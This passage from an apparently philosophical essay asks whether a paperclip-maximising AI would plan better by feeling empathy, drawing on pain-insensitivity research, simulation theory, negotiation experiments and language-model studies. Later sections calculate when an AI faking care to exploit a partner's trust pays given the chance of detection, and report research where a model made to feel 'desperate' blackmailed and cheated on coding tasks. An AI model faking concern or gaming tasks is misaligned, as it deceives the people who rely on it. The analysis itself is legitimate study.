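We can work out what this would do to Clippy's plans. Suppose an outcome $o$ covers two possibilities. In $o_1$ the factory workers' pain feels the way pain feels to most people, and in $o_2$, which is physically identical, it feels like nothing at all. Both contain the same number of paperclips, so $N(o_1) = N(o_2) = N(o)$, and

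$$P(o_1 \mid a)\,N(o_1) + P(o_2 \mid a)\,N(o_2) = P(o \mid a)\,N(o)$$

The number of paperclips Clippy can expect from each action does not depend on how it divides the probability between the two possibilities, so it would gain no paperclips by finding out which one is real.

Pearce's side could avoid this result by claiming that feelings have effects that the physical facts do not determine. Pain might, for example, make people strike when all the physical facts about them suggest they will keep working. But then Clippy's forecasts would keep failing, and it could look for a pattern in the failures and correct for it. Astronomers similarly used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to work out roughly where Neptune was before anyone had identified it through a telescope.

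The weakness in Yudkowsky's argument is that his agent predicts everything about happiness that anyone could predict, which no real agent can do. A real agent has to forecast what people will do from limited evidence and in limited time, and having felt what they feel might help. Yudkowsky gives good reason to think that an agent that has never felt anything could in principle learn any fact relevant to paperclips, but he leaves open how much extra work this would take.

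### First-person facts

Pearce thought that Yudkowsky's account left out the first-person facts about what experiences are like. In his comments on HedWeb, he hoped that people would one day read these facts off the mathematics of physics. For now, someone can know all the third-person facts about echolocation and be "none the wiser" about what it is like. He suggested that humans would have to add a module to their brains to find out, with neurons wired and functioning like a bat's, and the sense organs to go with it.

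He also argued that minds can misrepresent feelings. Electrodes in the right part of the brain can make a person find everything funny, and Pearce imagined someone in this state watching their own child drown. The scene itself would seem funny, but the funniness would badly misrepresent what was happening to the child. He thought that people who enjoy watching animals squirm make the same kind of mistake. A complete representation of a panicking animal would include what the panic is like for the animal, which is not at all enjoyable.

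A representation can be accurate without sharing the properties of what it represents. A weather map can show that Seville is at 45 degrees without getting hot. People who enjoy an animal's panic would be wrong to think that the animal enjoys it too, but they may know perfectly well that it is terrified. Pearce accepted that someone without fellow feeling can know that others suffer and predict them well. He objected that knowing *that* an animal is terrified falls short of knowing what its terror is like.

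Pearce applied the same standard to humans as to the sentient paperclipper. He doubted that anyone could experience wanting paperclips in a way unconnected to pleasure and pain, since he suspected that nothing could matter to anyone without them. But if such an experience existed, he said, humans would be partly ignorant too, and they could remedy this by adding a module for it. A person with the module would then have two measures of value and no obvious way to choose between them. Pearce saw this problem and admitted that he was "floundering".

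An ordinary Clippy, which feels nothing, does not raise this difficulty for him. If Clippy has no experiences, humans can study how it works without missing any first-person facts about it, but Clippy would still be missing such facts about humans.

Pearce is probably right that an agent that has never suffered lacks something worth calling knowledge. But this lack would make Clippy a worse planner only if it reduced the number of paperclips Clippy could make, and Pearce gives no example in which it does.

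### Whether a model of a sufferer would suffer

A participant called Kawoomba, playing a mock inquisitor, tried to use Yudkowsky's confidence in prediction against him. Kawoomba argued that if Clippy can model a person almost perfectly, it must contain a subroutine that works in the same way as that person. Since Yudkowsky did not believe in philosophical zombies (imaginary physical duplicates of people that have no experiences), he should accept that the subroutine hurts whenever the person would. Clippy would then be in pain too, just as people say a human is in pain even though only part of the brain produces the pain. Kawoomba conceded that this pain would not directly guide Clippy's actions.

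One reply, illustrated with an example from mathematics, was that a prediction can be accurate without copying the process it predicts. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein, an English mathematician, proved that a certain kind of sequence always reaches zero. Each sequence starts with a number written using powers of 2, with any exponents written in the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the second changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, and the number of steps it takes to reach zero has more than 120 million digits. A program that worked through those steps would never finish in practice, but a program that just printed 0 would correctly predict where every such sequence ends.

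Clippy could often take such shortcuts. To predict a strike, it may need only the temperature on the factory floor and a record of past strikes. But the mathematical example shows only that some processes have shortcuts, and there may not be one for every question about people. To predict exactly what a particular person would say under torture, an agent might have to run something very like that person.

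Another participant pointed out that a simulation differs from a zombie, which is a physical duplicate of a person. A simulation does some of the same things as a person in a different material. Someone can therefore believe that an exact physical copy would feel pain and still doubt that a computer program would. Pearce would have some trouble using Kawoomba's argument himself, because in his HedWeb comments he left open whether an ordinary digital computer could have more than trivial consciousness. He thought the answer might depend on how brains bind many features into a single experience, and nobody knows how they do that.

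The participant who brought up Goodstein still thought it quite likely that Clippy would run some models that felt things, since it would have no reason to avoid them. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky had already worried that an AI trying to understand humans might model them in so much detail that some of the models would be people, who could suffer and would die when the AI discarded them. He wanted a "nonperson predicate", a test that would never pass a model that was a person. It would be acceptable for the test to reject some harmless models too, because the AI could use others.

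Bostrom called the same danger "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a machine creating trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, exposing them to various stimuli, and destroying them once they were no longer informative. In his example, the simulations' suffering does nothing to stop the machine.

If a perfect forecast requires a model that suffers, Pearce's side is partly right, because the best possible predictor would contain felt pain. But Clippy would have that pain as a by-product of predicting well, and would not need to seek out empathy. Containing a model that suffers is also not the same as knowing what suffering is like. For Clippy to know that, the model's pain would have to affect the part of Clippy that makes decisions, and whether it could depends on how Clippy is built.

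### People born unable to feel pain

The closest human test comes from people with congenital insensitivity to pain. They are born with missing or non-working nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage to the body. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) describes five adults with one genetic form of the condition. Three had lost the tips of their tongues in childhood by injuring themselves, and all had lost the ends of fingers or toes after minor injuries became infected.

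Being unable to feel pain made these people worse at looking after their bodies because they had no warning of injury. Other information can partly replace that warning. Zhang and colleagues recommended daily checks of feet, hands and joints, and a machine could use sensors to detect damage without needing to feel pain.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested whether people with congenital insensitivity to pain can judge pain in others. They compared twelve patients with a large control group of people who feel pain normally. The Neurocritic's blog post about the study, *Misery and Empathy* (2006), gives many of the details. None of the patients had flinched or grimaced at prolonged pinpricks, strong pressure, or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

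| Task | What people judged | Patients compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How much imaginary events would hurt, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | No difference in ratings of other people's pain |
| Faces | Whether facial expressions showed pain | Very similar |
| Video clips | How much accidents hurt, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, with no visible or audible reaction from the victim | Lower and more variable ratings, and weaker aversive reactions |

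The patients had never felt a dentist's drill, but they knew how much it hurts other people. They must have learned this largely from what others say and do, which is how Clippy would have to learn it. They could also judge pain from people's faces, and fell short only when they had to work out how much something hurt from the event alone.

"Lower" here means lower than the controls' ratings. The researchers had no independent measure of the gymnast's pain, so the controls could have misjudged it. It seems more likely that the patients did, because most people can draw on their own falls.

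*Is pain the price of empathy?* also measured emotional empathy, the tendency to share what other people feel. Emotional empathy was strongly related to judgements of pain among the patients, both from faces and from the clips, but the researchers found no such relation among the controls. This is some of the best evidence for Pearce's side, since it suggests that sharing people's feelings may help when someone has no pain of their own to remember. But a correlation among twelve people cannot show that empathy caused the better judgements.

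Three years later, as Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen healthy controls while showing them faces in pain and injuries to body parts. According to a popular theory, people understand someone else's pain by simulating it in their own pain circuits. As the theory would predict, two regions that researchers had linked to pain, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, became active in the controls. But they also became active in the patients, who had no pain of their own to simulate.

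Danziger's team suggested that these regions respond to how emotionally unpleasant the sight is. The groups still differed. Among controls, greater activity in the two regions went with greater bodily arousal, but Jarrett reports no such link among patients. Among patients only, higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions along the brain's midline that help people take someone else's perspective. More specifically, *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports that the patients' scores correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and in another part of the cingulate when they looked at faces.

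The patients may therefore have worked out what others felt in a different way. *Pain suffering and the self* describes a similar result in people born without a limb. Seeing someone else in pain in the limb they lacked activated their anterior insula, a region involved in emotional empathy, but they seemed to understand the pain by inference.

*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* is more cautious about the scans. The insula and cingulate may respond to anything that seems important, so activity there need not mean that the patients shared anyone's pain. The patients' brains may also have developed differently because they had never felt pain. The paper found that reducing people's own pain by hypnosis also reduced their brain responses to other people's pain, which suggests that ordinary people do draw on their own pain when they see someone else's. Humans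 may usually rely on felt pain to understand pain in others, even if some can understand it without ever having felt it.

Not all patients empathise well with others' pain. Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a book extract, describes Paul, who has never felt pain. He says, "I have a hard time showing empathy to someone who is in pain," and adds that pain is hard to understand without feeling it. This is one man's account of himself, but it fits the wide variation among the patients who rated the video clips.

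One woman's case comes close to the neurologist's version of Mary's story. *Case Report* (Wheeler, Lee and colleagues, 2015), by doctors at Cambridge, describes a patient with the condition who fractured her pelvis, probably during labour, without feeling it. Four months after the birth, she reported constant buzzing and electric shocks in her legs and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked. She now says her hip "hurts" and aches, and she has gone to a pain clinic for help. She also describes headaches, period pains and the sting of a graze.

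It is hard to say what the woman learned. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledged that words for pain have limited value when they come from someone who had never felt any before. They relied on her injury, her descriptions and her behaviour to conclude that she was in pain, because they had no way to compare her sensations with anyone else's. They also did not test whether she had become better at judging other people's pain, which would have been the most useful result for the question about Clippy.

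Unlike Clippy, all these patients know other kinds of distress. The five adults Zhang and colleagues studied had a full range of emotions, including painful ones, and people with the two more familiar genetic forms of the condition also feel emotional pain. Jarrett suggests that the patients in the brain scans may have drawn on their experience of grief or exclusion to empathise with physical pain. *tension type headache as unique pain* (2009), a reposted medical abstract, describes a patient whose only physical pain had been a headache brought on by bereavement. The patients could therefore understand an injury as something like a loss, whereas a Clippy that has never felt anything would have nothing to compare it with.

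Their successes may therefore overstate how well someone could understand suffering without any feeling at all. Their failures are also weak evidence that Clippy would fail, because they had to judge the gymnast's pain from a short clip, whereas Clippy could estimate the force of the landing and compare it with what thousands of people had said and done after similar falls.

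## Whether feeling with others improves prediction

An agent that has never felt anything might learn every fact about people relevant to making paperclips, and still plan badly because learning them took too long. GloriaSidorum's M, which shares other people's feelings, might get many of the same facts in a moment by noticing how it would feel in their place. If that shortcut is reliable, M has a practical advantage over N whenever time and computing power are limited, as they are for every real agent.

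### Theories and simulations of other minds

Philosophers have two main accounts of how people predict each other. The encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* describes the "theory theory" as the view that people apply a naive psychological theory, which might include the generalisations that thirsty people look for drinks and that people avoid what has hurt them. Most people could not write this theory down, just as most speakers could not write down the grammar of their language. According to the simulation theory, people instead try to reproduce someone else's state in their own minds and see what it leads to.

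Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the simulation theory separately in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed it. On this account, we predict what a friend will do by pretending to have the friend's beliefs and desires, making a decision on that basis, and attributing the decision to the friend instead of acting on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, this takes no general information about how people's minds work.

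One of Goldman's examples came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two travellers get stuck in the same traffic jam and reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people which traveller would be more upset, 96% chose the second. Goldman thought it more likely that respondents imagined being each traveller and compared their own reactions than that they consulted a psychological law about near misses.

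Metapsychology's review of *Simulating Minds*, Goldman's book on the subject, compares predicting people by theory and by simulation to two ways of checking whether a bridge is strong enough. An engineer can calculate the answer from the laws of physics or test a scale model in a wind tunnel. Using a model requires less knowledge of physics, but the model has to behave like the bridge. Someone who simulates another person already has a very good model, while an agent with a very different mind has a bad one.

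In the paperclip factory, a forecast of whether the workers will strike is worth $50q - 30$ paperclips if it is right with probability $q$. Suppose a human manager can predict this correctly 85% of the time by imagining being a worker. His forecast is worth 12.5 paperclips and takes almost no effort. A survey that is right 95% of the time is worth 17.5, but if it uses up resources that would have made 8 paperclips, he gains only 9.5, so if he can use only one method, he should use his imagination.

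If Clippy asked itself whether it would strike, the answer would always be no, because it would work in any heat for the sake of paperclips. If it trusted this answer, it would hire people every time, and its expected output would be 50 paperclips, 10 fewer than if it automated. Clippy should pay for the survey instead. It could also try to correct its simulation by pretending to dislike heat, but it would need a theory of how humans differ from itself to know what to pretend.

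Simulation can also fail between similar minds. In a 1992 paper, reprinted in a later collection as *Folk Psychology* (2011), Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols found none of Gordon's and Goldman's arguments convincing. One of their counterarguments used an experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Those who had picked their ticket wanted nearly nine dollars to sell it back, while those who were given one wanted about two. Most people don't expect this difference, but they should if they predict others by running their own decision-making, which presumably has the same quirk.

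Defenders of simulation replied that imagining you own a ticket may not affect you the same way as owning one. This is reasonable, but it also means that people can imagine themselves in someone else's position and get it wrong without noticing. In practice, people probably use both methods.

### Yudkowsky's "Sympathetic Minds"

Yudkowsky accepted something very like the simulation theory for humans. In his 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds*, he argued that brains are too complex for anyone, in one lifetime, to work out another person's mind from scratch the way people worked out gravity. He thought people manage it only because they can use their own similar brain as a hypothesis.

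Yudkowsky called this empathy, and used "sympathy" for smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt. What Pearce's side calls empathetic understanding is closer to his sympathy than to his empathy. Yudkowsky guessed that sympathy evolved because it led people to help their relatives and allies in many different situations. Wanting relatives to get what they want might have had the same effect, but the brain would have needed some definition of wanting. It could already mirror other people, so sympathy required only a small change.

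He thought that an AI could predict a person's state of mind without putting its own mind into that state. A person in a dark room cannot temporarily use their visual cortex for hearing, but a program can easily move computing power from one task to another. It can therefore build a separate model of the person it wants to predict, perhaps using quite different algorithms, and keep the model's data apart from its own.

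A paperclip maximiser that still depended on humans would model their likely reactions and do whatever made them favour it. It might display a smile when it made paperclips if that helped. Yudkowsky suggested that such an agent would see people as we might see a useful machine with levers. Some levers make the machine produce coins and others might make it fire a bullet, so the agent has reason to learn what each one does.

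The essay concedes much to Pearce's side. If Yudkowsky was right, humans could hardly predict one another without using their own minds as models. But the essay denies that a predictor has to share the feelings it predicts. This denial was a guess about machines that did not exist in 2009, so the only available evidence came from humans.

### Feeling for an opponent in negotiations

Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, asked whether it helps negotiators more to understand an opponent's thoughts (perspective taking) or to connect with the opponent emotionally (empathy). Their participants were MBA students on negotiation courses.

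In the first study, 35 pairs of students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they couldn't reach a deal on price alone. But the seller needed money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. They could therefore agree on a lower price plus a job, and 24 pairs did. A week later, the students filled in questionnaires about how much they usually took other people's perspectives and felt empathy. Pairs who scored higher on perspective taking were more likely to have found the deal, while those who scored higher on empathy were somewhat less likely to, though this second result could easily have been chance.

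The second study used the same exercise with 76 new pairs and gave the buyers different instructions. Of the pairs whose buyer thought only about their own role, 39% reached a deal, compared with 54% when the buyer tried to imagine what the seller was feeling and 76% when the buyer tried to imagine what the seller was thinking. Only the difference between 39% and 76% was statistically significant, so the study does not firmly establish that imagining thoughts works better than imagining feelings.

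For the third study, 73 pairs played a recruiter and a job candidate who had to settle eight issues, including salary, bonus and holidays. Each outcome was worth a set number of points to each player. The two sides cared about some issues to different degrees, so they could both gain by trading. A perfect set of trades gave the pair 13,200 points between them. The average results were:

| What the recruiter focused on | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total |
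|---|---|---|---|
| Own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| Candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |
| Candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |

Recruiters who imagined the candidate's thoughts did significantly better for themselves than recruiters who focused on their own role. Those who imagined the candidate's feelings did slightly worse, though that difference may have been due to chance.

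The pairs' totals did not differ significantly between the two kinds of imagining, which suggests that the recruiters who imagined feelings did not understand their opponents much worse. Pairs whose recruiter imagined feelings earned 750 more points in total than pairs whose recruiter focused on their own role, but the candidate earned 1,173 more and the recruiter 423 fewer. The recruiters may have seen what the candidates wanted and then given them too much of it. If empathy worked like that in M, M would forecast as well as N and still end up with fewer paperclips.

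This was a classroom exercise with one short meeting per pair. Sellers in the second study were happiest with buyers who had imagined their feelings, and Galinsky and colleagues suggested that this goodwill might help in later negotiations. Asking people to imagine someone's feelings is also a weak way to make them share those feelings, so the experiments may provide little evidence about strong empathy.

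A follow-up by Gilin, Maddux, Carpenter and Galinsky (2013), three of whom had worked on the earlier study, had results more favourable to empathy. People who habitually took others' perspectives did better in a war game that depended on understanding an opponent's strategy, but more empathetic people did better in a coalition-forming game that depended on sensing emotional ties. Feeling for other people may therefore help most when the thing to predict is an emotional bond.

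### Imagining another person and asking them

A negotiator can do well without judging the other side accurately, for instance by being more willing to cooperate. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) therefore measured accuracy directly in 25 experiments. Some participants had to name the emotion in a photograph of a face or a pair of eyes, tell real smiles from fake ones, or spot lies. Others had to predict the opinions or tastes of a stranger, a friend or a spouse. In each experiment, the researchers told some participants to imagine themselves in the other person's position and gave a control group no such instruction.

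Of 336 people who read descriptions of some of the tests, about 68% predicted that the advice would make participants more accurate. Across all 25 experiments, it made them slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. In one experiment, participants who tried to empathise with the person in each photograph did no better than the control group. In another, participants who consulted their own feelings did worse.

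The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In 104 couples, together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Participants who used whatever method they liked got 4.9 exactly right on average. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, got 4.0. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6. All the groups greatly overestimated their scores, and their confidence hardly varied with the method.

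The article by Galinsky and colleagues begins with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy offered the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a deal that let him save face. It credits the idea to Tommy Thompson, an adviser who had lived with Khrushchev. The story fits the results of Eyal and colleagues at least as well, because Thompson knew things about Khrushchev that nobody could have learned by imagining.

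Eyal and colleagues point out that the control groups in the 25 experiments were also guessing about other minds. These groups presumably used whatever fellow feeling they ordinarily have, so the experiments show only that deliberately trying to use more of it doesn't help, not that people could do without empathy.

Some of the earlier research that Eyal and colleagues discuss also suggests that people's own reactions can be very informative about others. In a 1987 study, married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their spouses agreed with them. In a 2017 study, participants guessed how someone else felt about a series of emotional pictures. Some watched a video of the person's face, and others saw the pictures. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate, probably because they could go by how the pictures made them feel.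 This is the least demanding way to simulate a similar mind, and the result is good evidence that M would sometimes have an advantage. To do as well, N would need a record of how people had responded to similar pictures.

But even between similar minds, reports can predict feelings better than imagination can, and N can use reports too. In a 2009 study, people predicted their own enjoyment of a future event better from one other person's report of it than from details of the event, though most had expected the details to be more useful.

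### Whether people who share feelings read them better

Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008), in *It Takes Two*, studied differences between people. They filmed volunteers talking about happy and unhappy events in their lives. Each speaker then watched the recording and used a sliding scale to rate how good or bad they had felt at each moment. Another 33 people each watched 20 clips and used the same scale to track how they thought the speaker felt. The accuracy score for each of the 660 viewings was the correlation between the viewer's ratings and the speaker's.

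The viewers did moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.47. A questionnaire had measured how strongly each viewer tended to share other people's emotions, but these scores were almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. The speaker mattered more, and viewers were more accurate about people who described themselves as expressive. More empathetic viewers had an advantage with the most expressive speakers but not with the least expressive ones.

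This makes sense if people have to pick up a feeling from someone's face or voice before they can share it. Empathy would then be less useful to a planner, because the people whose feelings are hardest to predict are often those who show them least.

Other studies have found weak links or none. In *Age-related differences in facial emotion recognition across adulthood*, accuracy in recognising emotions from faces correlated at 0.06 with emotional empathy, which was not significant, and at 0.13 with the ability to understand others' points of view. *Individual differences in empathy are associated with apathy-motivation* reports slightly higher correlations of 0.15 and 0.17, but neither kind of empathy predicted accuracy after the researchers allowed for the overlap between them.

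The result most favourable to empathy comes from *Empathic Accuracy in Female Adolescents with Conduct Disorder*, which tested about fifty girls, some with serious behavioural problems. Girls who reported more concern for others were better at following changes in a speaker's emotions, but the correlation was 0.33, so concern would account for only about a ninth of the variation in accuracy.

All these studies measured empathy by asking people to rate their own, and people may not know how empathetic they are. *Not As Good as You Think?* found that people who usually feel more positive emotion rate themselves as more empathetic but are worse at judging what others feel. Better measures might reveal a stronger link between empathy and prediction.

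Brain damage seems to provide stronger evidence that feeling matters. Zaki and colleagues note that some patients who have lost much of their capacity to feel disgust or fear also have trouble recognising that emotion in others. The obvious explanation for simulation theorists is that these patients can no longer use their own disgust or fear as a model.

But one of the studies they cite, by the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs and colleagues in 2005, found a different cause in a woman with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. She was bad at recognising fearful faces because she didn't look at the eyes. When the researchers told her to look at them, she recognised fear about as well as other people did. She had needed information from the eyes and could use it without getting her fear back.

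Brain scans suggest that most people use more than one method to judge what others feel. Zaki, Weber and colleagues (2009) found in *The neural bases of empathic accuracy* that accurate judgements of emotion went with activity both in regions associated with mirroring other people and in regions associated with reasoning about their mental states. In a later review, Zaki and Ochsner (2012) described evidence that sharing an experience and working out what someone is thinking are separable routes to empathy. This is consistent with the ability of patients who cannot feel pain to recognise it in faces.

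### Language models

It is hard to find anyone like N, because every human control group consists of people with feelings. Language models may come closest. They learn to predict what text comes next from enormous quantities of human writing, and nobody has established that they feel anything.

In a 2025 study in *Communications Psychology*, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five standard tests of emotional intelligence to six language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The tests describe situations and ask, for example, what someone is probably feeling or what would best help them calm down. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the studies that validated the tests. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new questions for each test, and 467 human participants found the new versions about as difficult as the old ones.

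Doing well on such a test means agreeing with the people who wrote the answer key, which is not quite the same as predicting what someone will do. Another 2025 paper, by Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues in *Nature*, tested prediction more directly. They took an existing language model and trained it further on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did. These were mostly choices in games and laboratory tasks, so the result does not show that Centaur could predict how a grieving person would act.

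A model may also have seen a published test, or many discussions of similar questions, during training. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a familiar puzzle about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly answered that someone who reads the label will expect chocolate. But it gave the same answer when Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but high scores on familiar tests can still overstate how well a newer model would do in an unfamiliar situation.

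Pearce's side could also object that language models learned about emotions from people who have them. Millions of writers have described what grief and pain do to them, so the models may be relying indirectly on human experience. This is true, but N could do the same, since Clippy could read those descriptions too. The objection would be stronger if Clippy had to predict the behaviour of creatures that suffered but had never described or shown it.

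If language models feel something, they are not examples of N. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied the internal activity of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found patterns that correspond to particular emotions, such as fear or desperation, and become active when the emotion is relevant to the text. When the researchers strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks. They called these patterns functional emotions and said the patterns do not show that the model has any subjective experience.

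In "Sympathetic Minds", Yudkowsky expected an AI to keep its model of a human's emotions separate from its decision-making. But Anthropic's researchers identified the emotion patterns using stories about fictional characters, and the same patterns affected the model's own behaviour. So a system that learns to represent emotions in order to predict text may not keep them separate from its decisions. This slightly supports Pearce's side, but being influenced by a representation of desperation is very different from wanting to relieve someone else's desperation. In the blackmail test, the influence made the model treat people worse.

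### Limited and ideal planners

Feeling with others helps a human planner predict other people when time is short. It works best when the other person is similar to the planner, is in a situation the planner can easily imagine, and shows what they feel. Otherwise, asking the person usually works better, but people are bad at noticing when they should switch to asking.

A limited machine may not have the same trade-off. Training a language model takes a huge amount of computing power, but afterwards it can answer a question about someone's feelings in seconds. N could therefore lose to M while still learning about people and catch up later, even with limited resources.

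An ideal planner would not need shortcuts, so it would need empathy only for predictions it could not make otherwise. None of these experiments has found such a prediction, but they could not have ruled one out, since the human participants all had feelings and the machines made many mistakes. Still, when people or machines have misread others, better information has often been enough to improve the result, and N can get better information without feeling anything.

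## Whether an agent gains by becoming empathetic

An agent that predicts people perfectly can still lose business if they don't trust it, and most people would rather deal with someone who cares what happens to them. GloriaSidorum's empathetic M might therefore get better offers than N, even if N predicts people's behaviour just as well. This would give Clippy a reason to become empathetic, or at least to seem so.

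### Emotions as commitments

Robert Frank, an American economist, developed an idea of this kind in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. He wanted to explain why people have emotions that make them act against their own interests. In one of his examples, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Suing Smith would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, so a coldly rational Jones would not sue. Smith knows this and takes the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be furious and sue even at a loss, he leaves it alone. Jones keeps the briefcase because of his temper, and he never loses the $300.

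Guilt can do the same for promises. It can hold people back when a dispassionate calculation favours cheating, as Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. An employer who can tell that someone would feel guilty about stealing can safely leave that person in charge of the till. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, the key to Frank's theory is the difference between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward. Honest people lose money each time they pass up a chance to cheat, but they may gain more from the people who trust them.

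The theory does not favour kindness in particular. In *46 Emotions*, Collins illustrates the uses of anger by quoting Richard Nixon on his "Madman Theory", a plan to make the North Vietnamese believe that he might do anything to end the war. An agent that wants better terms might gain more by becoming vengeful than by becoming empathetic. Nixon hoped to benefit just by pretending, and Clippy could try that too.

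### When faking pays

Suppose a steel supplier gives her best terms only to partners who care about her. If she knows that Clippy does, the deal yields 90 paperclips. If Clippy only pretends to care, it can exploit her trust and make 120. But if she detects the pretence, she offers much worse terms and Clippy makes 20. Write $d$ for the chance that she detects it. A faker can expect

$$120(1-d) + 20d = 120 - 100d$$

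paperclips, which is more than 90 only if $d$ is below 0.3. More generally, if real concern yields $H$, undetected faking yields $F$ and detected faking yields $C$, faking pays when

$$d < \frac{F-H}{F-C}$$

The table shows how the threshold moves when real concern always yields 90:

| Situation | Undetected faker gets | Detected faker gets | Faking pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
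| Original example | 120 | 20 | 30% |
| Less to gain by faking | 100 | 20 | 12.5% |
| More to gain by faking | 190 | 20 | 59% |
| Supplier can refuse to deal at all | 120 | 0 | 25% |
| Supplier can also destroy 180 paperclips | 120 | −180 | 10% |
| Supplier can hardly refuse | 120 | 80 | 75% |

If a detected faker would get 90 anyway, Clippy gains by faking unless detection is certain. The prospect of future deals makes faking less attractive. If detection also loses Clippy a second deal worth 90, Clippy gains by faking in the first deal only if the chance of detection is below about 16%.

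In an experiment published in 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people can predict each other's cheating. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose privately whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *The Origins of Fair Play*, by the British economist Ken Binmore (2007), each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does.

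The students in Frank's experiment talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, then each played for money with the other two. They defected about 26% of the time. Their predictions were right 81% of the time when they expected a partner to cooperate and 57% of the time when they expected a partner to defect. These figures imply that the students foresaw about 40% of the defections and wrongly expected defection from about 11% of the cooperators.

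If the supplier were as perceptive as these students, and gave the worse terms to anyone she suspected of faking, an agent that really cared could expect about 82 paperclips, only slightly more than the 80 or so a faker could expect. Clippy would probably be better at faking than a student, but its partners might also be able to inspect its code.

### Binmore's objections

In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) rejects the idea that people can reliably read one another's dispositions. He calls it the Transparent Disposition Fallacy and remarks that any newspaper contains plenty of successful deceit. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) asks why evolution would preserve emotions that stop people from cheating and, if such emotions exist, why nearly everyone in the laboratory ends up defecting after playing the Prisoner's Dilemma for money about ten times.

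Frank's answer to the question about evolution was that honest people need not take over. In one of his models, two cooperators get a payoff of 4 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Cooperators can give up 1 to inspect a potential partner, which guarantees them 3 if they then deal only with other cooperators. When more than three quarters of the population cooperates, trusting a random partner yields more than 3 on average, so nobody inspects and defectors prosper. When the share is lower, cooperators inspect, find each other and do better than the defectors. The population therefore settles at 75% cooperators.

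The laboratory results are harder to dismiss, but players in these experiments are usually anonymous, whereas Frank's theory applies to people who can assess each other.

Binmore thinks reciprocity explains most cooperation. In the Antwerp diamond market, traders pass stones around for examination without written contracts, and they stop dealing with anyone they suspect of misconduct. Binmore quotes Hume, who says he learns "to do service to another, without bearing him any real kindness" because he expects the other person to return it. Clippy could keep its promises to the steel supplier for the same reason, without feeling anything for her.

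Reciprocity works only if people find out who has cheated. In *The evolution of fairness norms*, Seabright (2006) objected that Binmore must assume hunter-gatherers monitored each other very reliably. Real concern would be most useful to Clippy where the supplier could not check Clippy's actions but could tell what sort of agent it was.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that agents who care only about their own goals have reason to become trustworthy. A "straightforward maximiser" picks whichever act best serves its goals at the time, so it defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, even though defecting would yield more. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to become a constrained maximiser because doing so gets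 an agent the most it can in practice get from dealing with other constrained maximisers, and since it is rational to acquire this disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

Gauthier did not assume that people can read each other perfectly. He thought they were "translucent", so that others could judge their dispositions better than by guessing. Suppose that a proportion $r$ of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability $p$. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakes the other for one of its own kind, and suffers for it, with probability $q$. In all other cases both players defect. With Binmore's payoffs, a constrained maximiser can expect $1 + rp - (1-r)q$ points and a straightforward one can expect $1 + 2rq$. Constraint pays if

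$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}$$

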